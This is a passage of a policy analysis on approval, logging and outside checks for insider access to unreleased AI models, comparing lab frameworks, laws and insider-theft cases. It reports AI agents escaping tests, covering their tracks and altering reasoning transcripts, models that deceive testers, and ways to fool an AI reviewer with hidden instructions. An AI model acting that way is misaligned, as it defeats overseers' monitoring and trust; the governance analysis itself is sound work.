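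Habryka objected that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky then clarified that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. He said he did not know why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", a larger category. He had the impression, though the decision was not his, that Anthropic was well protected against cloud staff who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights.

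Defenders of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, whose design gives Amazon's own operators no access to customers' data, and to an outside security firm that had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such designs. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without technical details that Anthropic has good reason to keep private.

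Habryka's criticism of the wording was better founded. When the company's own staff need several exchanges to establish whom an exclusion covers, readers can't use it to judge how well the weights are protected. Any rule on interactive access would have the same problem if it relied on a phrase like "access to the model" without saying whether prompting counts.

### What Anthropic's current policy says

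Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and leaves the details to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Those reports still exclude sophisticated insiders, and the February report repeats the disputed phrase about systems that process weights. In August, according to ai.rud.is, the company said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

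The policy also contains a far stricter standard, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. It would apply once AI systems can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get no significant help from its AI systems in causing a catastrophe. The argument must cover internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, along with "compartmentalization, controls and/or monitoring" that prevents anyone on staff, including the chief executive, from getting around it.

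That is the closest any of the five companies has come to a published standard for misuse by its own staff through conversation. But because of the words "and/or", a company could meet it with good monitoring and no approvals. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to the standard unilaterally. It promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument of this sort, but only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will reach the relevant capability as soon as early 2027, so the gap between what it recommends and what it currently promises could matter within months.

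Anthropic is already subject to some outside checks. It must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, in either AI research or misaligned behaviour, than those it has analysed publicly. About once a year, another organisation reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. A Risk Report requires outside review if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request an outside review. These measures test the company's account of its risks but do not require an outsider to examine individual sessions.

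### RAND's five security levels

Anthropic's recommendations refer to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest kind of attack that a developer can probably defeat.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough budget of one attack |
|---|---|---|
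| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers who pick easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND's level 3 covers insider threats. ASL-3 excludes any insider who can request access to weight systems, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3, despite the matching number. Anthropic's industry-wide standard for automated research calls for security roughly at level 4.

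Nevo and colleagues urge developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, harden model interfaces so that nobody can extract the weights through them, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. Requiring a second person's approval would fit such a programme because it reduces standing access. But the scale measures only protection against theft, so a laboratory could reach level 5 and still let any employee ask a helpful-only model anything.

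### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's rule for weights resembles Anthropic's. The company wrote in a 2024 account of its research infrastructure that access to storage holding sensitive weights requires approval from more than one party. The AccessManager service that handles such requests also covers other sensitive resources. OpenAI has not disclosed whether AccessManager covers unreleased or helpful-only models, or how many employees can use one without requesting approval.

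OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is mostly about release. Models with "High" capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and only those with "Critical" capability, the next level up, also need safeguards during development. OpenAI has also published less than Anthropic about how much of its internal traffic it monitors.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, came close to a rule against acting alone. One of its proposed security levels would have changed the company's tools so that nobody outside the core research team could unilaterally access "raw model representations", essentially the weights. The next level up restricted access to hardened workstations with enhanced logging. Later versions replaced these descriptions with RAND's levels, and so gave less detail about approval. The third version, from September 2025,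 added reviews before large-scale internal deployment of models that pass certain thresholds for AI research. The approvals and audits that protect Google's live services may well cover some DeepMind systems, but the company has not published how they apply to a researcher with an unreleased model.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 instead limits who can use a dangerous model. If Meta judges a model to be "high" risk, it restricts access to a core research team while it works on mitigations. If the risk is "critical", it stops development and allows access only to a small number of experts. These limits cover conversations with the model as well as access to its weights, so in that respect they are broader than two-party control. But they take effect only after Meta has recognised the danger, and Meta has not said publicly whether a member of the core team can then work alone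 or unrecorded.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has disclosed the least. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 asserts that its security is sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing Grok, its main model. It does not set out an approval procedure for weights or for internal use.

If a company doesn't disclose a control, that is only weak evidence that it lacks one. Security teams have reasons not to describe their controls, and any of these companies may be stricter than its documents suggest. Still, employees, regulators and customers can only hold a company to what it has published.

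### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for the first frontier AI laws. This helps explain why the laws leave so much to the companies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use most directly. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send a state emergency agency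 a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 requires neither a second person's approval nor session logs. Each company chooses its own methods for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines, roughly, as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most conceivable misuse by one employee would fall below that threshold. But the act makes whatever a company puts in its framework enforceable, including any promise to log all internal sessions, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies can avoid this by making promises in other documents. Anthropic, for example, keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

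New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments after its passage brought it close to SB 53, so it too requires large developers to explain how they manage risk from internal use. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Like SB 53, it leaves approval and session logs to the developer.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For unreleased models, signatories agree to keep a register of where the weights are stored, monitor access to them, and authorise only the people and software that need it. They also agree to regular audits of those authorisations and to background checks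 on staff who could obtain the weights. Each person with access therefore has a documented permission, but a signatory can comply without having a second person approve each use. The listed measures do not include session logs of ordinary conversations.

The AI Act also has a gap for models that never reach the market. Its duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, and a recital exempts models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company might claim that exemption for something like Anthropic's Model 2. A regulator might answer that a model which writes the code and training data for the next product is essential to that product. Kwon and Casper treat this kind of uncertainty about scope as one of the main ways internal systems can escape regulation. Another is that one-time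 assessments go out of date as a company keeps changing its internal models.

### The White House Accord and bills in Congress

The newest American commitments may eventually address internal access more directly. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

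As of 5 December those standards do not exist, so it is too early to say that the Accord sets any rule on approval or logging. "Internal controls" could mean anything from a list of responsible managers to compulsory session logs. The auditors may matter more than the wording, because they could compare what a company has promised with the access its staff actually have. However, the commitments remain voluntary, so a company that ignored an auditor's findings would risk embarrassment more than punishment.

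*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares the three major proposals before Congress, none of which was law at the time. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would leave stricter state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
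- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That is a government's approval of a product, and would not by itself affect who uses the model beforehand.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

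Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would probably do the most to expose unrecorded use, because an evaluator inside a laboratory could ask for the logs and notice if there were none. Transformer's comparison doesn't suggest that any of the bills would require a researcher to get a colleague's agreement before opening a session.

### Approval, logs and outside checks compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means the company has not published a rule, though it may have one. The entries for laws list what each law requires, and companies may do more.

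| Developer or law | Approval for weights | Approval for interactive access | Logging | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Second person, for a limited time | Undisclosed | Most internal use; central records of critical development are a goal for 1 January 2027 | Yearly review of procedures; external review of some Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | More than one party | Undisclosed | Monitors some internal use; extent of logging undisclosed | Undisclosed for internal access |
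| Google DeepMind | Limits on unilateral access proposed in 2024; current rule undisclosed | Undisclosed | Enhanced logging proposed in 2024; current rule undisclosed | Undisclosed for internal access |
| Meta | Undisclosed | Small groups only for the riskiest models; approval of sessions undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed for internal access |
| xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed for internal access |
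| California SB 53 | Not required; company must explain how it protects weights | Not required | Session logs not required | State receives summaries of internal-use risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not required; close to SB 53 | Not required | Session logs not required | State receives incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Authorised people only; second approver not required | Not required | Monitoring of access to weights; session logs not required | EU regulators can request information |
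| White House Accord | Standards due 31 January 2027 | Standards due 31 January 2027 | Standards due 31 January 2027 | Outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Bills in Congress | None in force | None in force | None in force | SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies |

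## Three views on access by one researcher

Published company rules and the main laws leave open whether a researcher may use an unreleased model alone and without a record. There are three main views. On the approval view, a second person must agree to every privileged session, and the session must be logged. On the logging view, the company logs and reviews every session but requires approval only for a few actions. On the free-access view, which has the fewest open supporters, the company vets its researchers and then lets them work as they like.

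Privileged access means access that ordinary users do not get: to a model's weights, to a model with its safeguards removed, to an unreleased model, or to the systems that train and run models. The category is wide enough to include both a virologist questioning a helpful-only model and an engineer asking a coding model due for release next month to fix a typo. Some of the disagreement probably arises because people have different kinds of access in mind.

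Hardly anyone has set out any of these views in full. The arguments below combine points from several writers, many of whom were mainly concerned with slightly different problems, such as the theft of weights or models escaping human control.

### The approval view

The case for requiring approval and a log every time runs as follows.

1. Some models inside a laboratory are more dangerous than anything the public can use.
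2. One person with such a model could do severe harm in a single session, and nobody can undo that harm by reading the log afterwards.
3. The laboratory can't reliably tell beforehand which employee, or which stolen account, will do this.
4. A second person and a log together prevent more misuse than either does alone.
5. When the harm could be severe and permanent, preventing it is worth some delay.

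Therefore, nobody should open a privileged session without a second person's approval and a log.

The claim that internal models are more dangerous has the most support. The think tank IAPS, which also published the risk-reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues, says in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that these models may be far ahead of public ones in cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI research. That would make them prime targets for theft, misuse and sabotage.

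Theo Bearman, who helped write the guide, proposed a remedy called differential security in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which the newsletter The Attack Surface published in May 2026. A company would compare each internal model with its leading public model and, by default, give stronger protection to any that posed additional risk. That protection should reach at least level 4 on RAND's scale, one level above where Bearman puts the companies' current security.

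A company would first need a complete list of its internal models, including variants that a small team made for one experiment. An automated process would then pick out the models that need a full evaluation. Assessors would ask what a thief could do with the model, what would happen if an attacker tampered with it, which internal systems it can reach and how it differs from the model it came from. Bearman points out that some internal variants may never be evaluated. A rule that applies only after a model crosses a danger threshold would miss them.

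Bearman also reports that the gap between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has shrunk from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If an attacker can work that fast, reading a log days later may be too late to prevent harm.

Two researchers at GovAI, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, doubt that outsiders can rely on the laboratories' own assurances. Chan told reporters at a Washington briefing, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." He said that models inside laboratories have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that companies have not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems, though he did not cite a specific case. The Brennan Center for Justice,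 an American law and policy institute, also wants regulation that requires safeguards for risky internal uses of advanced models as well as for public releases (Toh 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*).

Some of the people who work with these models are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe their company can safely release its strongest models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks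 are. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal warnings about security at OpenAI to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

The sources told Mills that staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. If they did, rules on internal access would matter much more, because the companies would never run their pre-launch checks. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers how it uses models itself. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But a slower release also means that staff use the model for longer before anyone else sees it.

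These employees mostly fear models that deceive their testers, and a colleague who approves a session can't do much about a model that hides its reasoning. Their fears support the approval view mainly as evidence that people who know the models think the stakes are high.

Stix and colleagues come closest to a detailed plan for the controls themselves. They suggest that laboratories borrow from the dual-control systems for nuclear weapons, multi-party authorization in ordinary computing, and the limits that other industries place on controlled substances. Access would narrow as a model became more capable, so a cleared security research team might have full use of a model while the sales team had little or none. All large fine-tuning jobs (further training that changes how a model behaves) would be monitored. An oversight board would review usage every day and regularly audit who has permission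 to do what.

They compare this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer has holes, but if a threat gets through one layer, the next may stop it. This is the best argument for requiring both approval and a log, since each covers a gap in the other.

None of these writers asks for a second person in every privileged session. Stix and colleagues offer dual control as one source of ideas, and they deliberately focus on loss of control and on small groups gaining too much power, leaving out most other misuse. Bearman writes mainly about stolen or compromised models. A supporter of the approval view therefore has to add that a conversation with a dangerous model is itself a sensitive operation, because nobody can take back the answer. That is plausible for a helpful-only model with expert knowledge of viruses, but hard to believe about the engineer's typo. The view is therefore most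 convincing when combined with something like Bearman's sorting process, to decide which models need the full procedure.

### The logging view

Anthropic's current practice comes closest to this view. The company requires approval for access to weights and relies on monitoring for most other internal use.

1. Employees have a lot to lose, so a good chance of discovery will deter most of them from misusing a model.
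2. A log covers everything a person does in a session, while an approver usually sees only the request.
3. AI reviewers can read far more of these logs than people can.
4. People who have to approve requests all day stop reading them.
5. A few actions, such as copying weights or removing safeguards, are rare and hard to reverse.

Therefore, a laboratory should log and review every session, and require a second person's approval only for those few actions.

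The argument from deterrence depends on a difference between employees and outsiders. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, an essay on AI and computer security, uses Facebook as an example. Facebook has an enormous number of users, so it relies on automatic barriers that should never reveal a stranger's private messages, whatever a user types into a new post. Engineers need much broader access than such barriers can allow, so colleagues check their code and sensitive commands. These checks take human labour, but there are far fewer engineers than users, and engineers can't keep probing the defences until something works, because the company can fire them or have them arrested after a failed attempt.

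Suppose, for illustration, reviewers have a 30% chance of catching each session in which someone misuses a model, and the sessions are independent. An employee who needs ten sessions then has a 97% chance of being caught (1 − 0.7¹⁰), while one who needs a single session has a 30% chance. Deterrence should therefore work quite well against distillation, which takes many exchanges. It should work less well against someone who wants one answer and has already decided to leave. It also does little against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, since the outsider doesn't care if the employee loses their job.

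The US government monitors user activity on all its classified networks. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the well-established measures against insiders. The paper also points out that insiders can cause harm through carelessness or while believing they are doing right. This favours broad monitoring, because a careless person has no bad intent for an approver to detect and may not know that a session is risky. But the government also decides who may see classified information and keeps vetting those people afterwards.

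Delaney and colleagues divide the controls in much the same way as in the logging view. They want developers to tell regulators whether they log all interactions with internal models and whether they search those logs for unusual patterns. They mention multi-party authorization only for "sensitive operations". They think the risk depends on how much more an internal model can help a wrongdoer than public models can. If the difference is negligible, requiring a second person's approval does little to reduce the risk.

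RAND's latest security framework, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also offers some support. It extends RAND's five security levels from model weights to research secrets, such as a more efficient way to train a model. Level 3 is meant to give meaningful protection against insiders and includes temporary privileges and software that looks for unusual user behaviour. Access that requires two people appears only at level 4, along with radio shielding, isolated networks and strict rules on foreign travel. The framework doesn't cover conversations with models, but its ordering suggests that these specialists see requiring a second person as a demanding measure for the most sensitive material.

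The least certain part of the argument is the claim about AI reviewers. Human reviewers could never read every conversation in a large laboratory, but a model could read each one as it happened. It could mark mildly odd prompts for later review, and if a prompt looked catastrophic, it could hold back the reply and alert someone. The reviewer would then be doing much of an approver's job, so the choice between logging and approval would be less stark. But Anthropic's main monitor has so far read only a tiny share of ordinary conversations, so even the laboratory closest to practicing the logging view has not yet built the system that view requires.

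Having an AI reviewer read more won't help if its judgments are unreliable. Chan told reporters that the AI tools investigators used on the records of OpenAI's escaped agents were "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. Manning added that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their reasoning. A researcher's typed questions are probably easier to judge than a record that a capable agent has tampered with. But a researcher at an AI laboratory is unusually well placed to fool a model, for example by hiding instructions to the reviewer inside an innocent-looking document. Supporters can answer that the researcher can't practise against the real reviewer without risking discovery.

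The logging view's short list of actions that need approval also has a problem. It requires a second person when someone removes a model's safeguards, but in a helpful-only model somebody has already removed them, perhaps months ago and with proper approval. If the next hundred researchers can each open a session with that model on their own, the original approval protected very little. A consistent supporter of the logging view should probably require approval to use such a model as well as to make it. The logging and approval views would then agree about some of the most dangerous sessions and differ mainly over ordinary unreleased models.

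### The free-access view

Nobody prominent seems to have argued in print that researchers should have unlogged access to unreleased models. People have instead published warnings about the drawbacks of security and about companies that search their employees' messages. The case below is therefore a reconstruction, and some of the people whose arguments it uses would probably reject its conclusion.

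1. Safety researchers need models without restrictions, and they need to try many things with them that nobody planned.
2. AI capabilities are advancing quickly, so anything that slows safety research is itself dangerous.
3. Complete session logs would expose researchers' private lives and help managers find dissenters.
4. The public relies on those dissenters to learn about dangers inside laboratories.
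5. A determined insider has other ways to do harm, so the controls mostly burden honest people.

Therefore, once a laboratory has vetted its researchers, it should let them work freely.

Researchers need unrestricted models to measure dangerous knowledge and to study misbehaviour. This work is hard to describe in advance because researchers choose the next question in response to a strange reply. A researcher who must explain each session beforehand may stick to experiments that are easy to explain.

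Many people inside the laboratories would accept the point about speed. Mills quotes a September post in which Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote that development is quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". The post supported slowing frontier development and was not about freer access. Still, if safety research is falling behind, it matters more when a safety researcher loses an hour waiting for an approver.

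Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts through worksheets, a two-day workshop and eight interviews, and found that measures placing a heavy burden on productivity, collaboration and culture were highly controversial. Few on either side denied that strong security was needed or that it was burdensome. They disagreed about whether the benefit outweighed the burden in a particular organisation. Bearman, whose proposal supports the approval view, likewise warns in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that proposals which ignore the people who must live with them will lead to more inertia, and wants companies to survey staff widely before tightening controls.

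But speed is a stronger argument against requiring approvals than against keeping logs. A server can save a conversation without noticeably delaying the researcher, so someone who cares only about speed can accept the logging view. The case for unrecorded sessions therefore depends on the free-access view's claims about privacy and dissent.

Employees tell AI tools about their holiday plans, health questions, applications for other jobs and grievances about managers, according to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026). Microsoft audits every interaction with Copilot, its office assistant, and copies the prompts and answers into a hidden folder that compliance staff can search. Illingworth adds that nobody has yet shown that an employer read such a chat and disciplined someone for its contents. Staff at an AI laboratory may use internal models for most of the working day, so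 their logs could be even more revealing.

This objection is stronger for everyday use than for the riskiest models. Few employees need a helpful-only model for personal matters such as complaining about a manager, so a company could give staff a separate assistant for these and promise not to read the conversations.

The worry about dissent has more history, much of it at OpenAI. In May 2024 the public learned that the company had pressed departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticise it, or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). A few weeks later, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. They argued that AI companies have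 strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, said that a team went through all his communications and then accused him of leaking. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, had seen no denials and judged that the accusation was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete. OpenAI has since reportedly automated part of such searches. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives a news article to a custom model that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email, and the model suggests where the information may have come from and who had access to it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats OpenAI's latest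 firings as evidence of the danger of self-policing.

Such a search could find much more if it included session logs. A researcher might ask a model whether a test result breaks the company's safety policy, or ask it to help draft a complaint to a regulator. If managers can read those exchanges, the researcher may never ask, and outsiders may never hear about the result.

Deleting the logs would be an odd response to this serious risk, because the company could still search email and Slack, as OpenAI reportedly does, and whistleblowers would lose a source of proof. If someone claimed that an executive had used a helpful-only model for personal ends, a session log might be the only evidence. It would be better to tighten the limits on access to the logs by barring managers from reading them and allowing searches only for listed dangers, such as weapons or copied weights. These rules would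 reduce the threat to dissenters, although the people who enforce them would still work for the company.

The last premise, that determined insiders have other routes, is correct for research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal them, and their experts thought that exploiting people and sloppy procedures was highly feasible for attackers at every level. An employee can give away an idea over dinner or in a conference talk, where session logs won't record it.

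This applies much less to the model itself. Nobody can memorise a frontier model, so a person who wants its help with a weapon has to use it or find a substitute. The argument therefore works only if a substitute, such as a public model or the insider's own expertise, would be almost as good. Vetting doesn't fully solve the problem either. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents in particular are hard to catch.

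### Where the views part

The table applies the three views to four tasks.

| Task | Approval view | Logging view | Free-access view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code with a model that is about to go on sale | Approval and a log, unless the company has found the model no riskier than public ones | Log | Neither |
| Asking a helpful-only model about a virus | Approval and a log | Log, and approval if using the model counts as removing safeguards | Neither, for a vetted researcher |
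| Running an agent on the systems that train models | Approval and a log | Log, and approval if the agent can change safeguards or copy weights | Neither, for a vetted researcher |
| Copying the weights | Approval and a log | Approval and a log | Probably approval |

The last entry is a reasonable guess. Research seldom requires a private copy of a frontier model, so a defender of free access gives up little by accepting that such copies need approval. The views nearly agree on weights and differ mainly on conversations and agents.

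Part of that dispute is about values, such as how much privacy people should have at work. Much of the rest depends on five factual questions.

1. How likely is an insider to misuse a model, and how much harm could follow? The approval view can survive if such insiders are rare, provided that one of them could do enormous damage. The free-access view needs the risk to be small, or needs public models to be almost as useful to a wrongdoer.
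2. What has happened when companies failed to record internal use? Supporters of logging expect missing records to have hidden misuse or held up investigations. If companies lost nothing by it, the privacy objection becomes harder to dismiss.
3. Does a second person prevent misuse? The approval view assumes that approvers notice bad requests and refuse them. If they usually click "yes", the log is doing most of the work.
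4. How much time and research do approval and logging cost? A two-minute wait once a week would hardly trouble a safety researcher, but an overnight wait before every experiment might.
5. Who can approve, or refuse, requests from executives and AI agents? All three views tend to picture an ordinary employee with a manager and a job to lose. An executive may be able to dismiss the approver, and an agent has no job to lose and could make thousands of requests a day.

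## How likely and how harmful is misuse by an insider?

No public case involves an employee who used an unreleased model to harm people outside the company. The closest is probably one in which contractors got a key to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that episode to be low-risk. Most other known insider cases at AI companies are thefts of trade secrets, and a couple involve tampering with a model or its training. These cases are only indirect evidence about misuse of models, but they show how insiders behave and how long companies take to notice.

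### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps its data centres train AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying files in May 2022 and uploaded more than 500 to a personal account over about a year. He pasted their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google logged employees' file transfers and used both software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity, but it didn't discover the uploads until December 2023.

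Shortly after Ding started copying, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company. Google first caught him that December, when he uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files.

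Three weeks later, Google's security staff received a tip that Ding had been pitching investors in Beijing, The Wire China reported. They searched his network history and found the rest. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller,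 *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Ding took information about chips, data centres and the software that runs them, not a model, so a rule requiring approval to access model weights would not have stopped him. Google's records were good enough to reconstruct a year of theft, but nobody connected the evidence in them until a tip arrived. It is also worrying that a thief the judge considered feeble went undetected for so long at a company with Google's resources.

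### Other cases at AI companies

xAI accuses one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, of a much quicker theft. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* gives the company's version of events. Li allegedly copied confidential files to personal storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. That same week he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock, in sales that xAI itself helped arrange. A routine security review turned up the copying after he had left. xAI also claims that Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)).

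xAI then sued OpenAI as well. A federal judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and left open what Li himself did.

Two other cases from 2026 have less to do with AI models. In February prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets from Google and other companies and moving data to unauthorised places, including Iran (U.S. Department of Justice, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). The Google secrets concerned a processor for its Pixel phones (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets*, 2026). In July Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, with claims about stolen laptops and moles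 (Forlini, *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*, 2026).

Sabotage is rarer in the public record. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, accuses a doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with code in an internal model-training project in June and July 2024. The company says he was unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that Chinese companies seldom sue interns, especially for so much. ByteDance says the tampering did not affect its official projects.

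At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time one day in May 2025, somebody changed the instructions of xAI's public chatbot, Grok. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

The Grok and ByteDance cases are closer to model misuse than the thefts are, because they involve interference with a model or its training. But nobody in either case used an unreleased model's abilities against other people.

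### Two cases at Twitter

Two older cases at Twitter are better analogies for interactive access, because the harm came through tools that staff used at work.

In 2015 Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep Twitter running, looked up the personal data of more than 6,000 users, including critics of the Saudi government. His job gave him no reason to look at the data, but his account gave him access to it. Twitter confronted him in December 2015 and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2019 US prosecutors charged that he had looked up the data for Saudi officials. They also charged Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

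Alzabarah could do harm without copying a whole database, because a dissident's phone number or location can be enough to get that person arrested. Nobody can take back that information, or a dangerous answer from a model, once someone has it.

In July 2020, outsiders phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be the company's IT help desk and directed them to a fake login page. The stolen logins let the attackers use an internal tool for managing accounts. They targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45 of them, including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk, to promote a bitcoin scam. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and put the proceeds at about $118,000, a very small sum given the access the attackers had.

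The employees in the 2020 case meant no harm, so vetting their loyalty more carefully would not have helped. A laboratory that estimates its risk only from the number of malicious employees will miss such attacks.

### General data on insiders

Researchers at CERT, a security division of Carnegie Mellon University, have collected insider cases for more than 20 years. In a 2005 study with the US Secret Service, they examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in critical industries. They defined insiders as current or former employees or contractors who intentionally exceeded or misused their authorised access. Most of the insiders had held technical jobs and had behaved worryingly at work beforehand. A bad event at work, such as a dismissal, usually triggered the attack. Fewer than half still had authorised access at the time of the attack.

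In 2012, Adam Cummings and colleagues at CERT published a study of 80 fraud cases in American financial services, 67 of which involved insiders. On average, 32 months passed between the start of a fraud and its discovery. Most of the insiders used simple methods and did not collude with anyone. Companies usually found out through an audit, a customer's complaint or a suspicious colleague.

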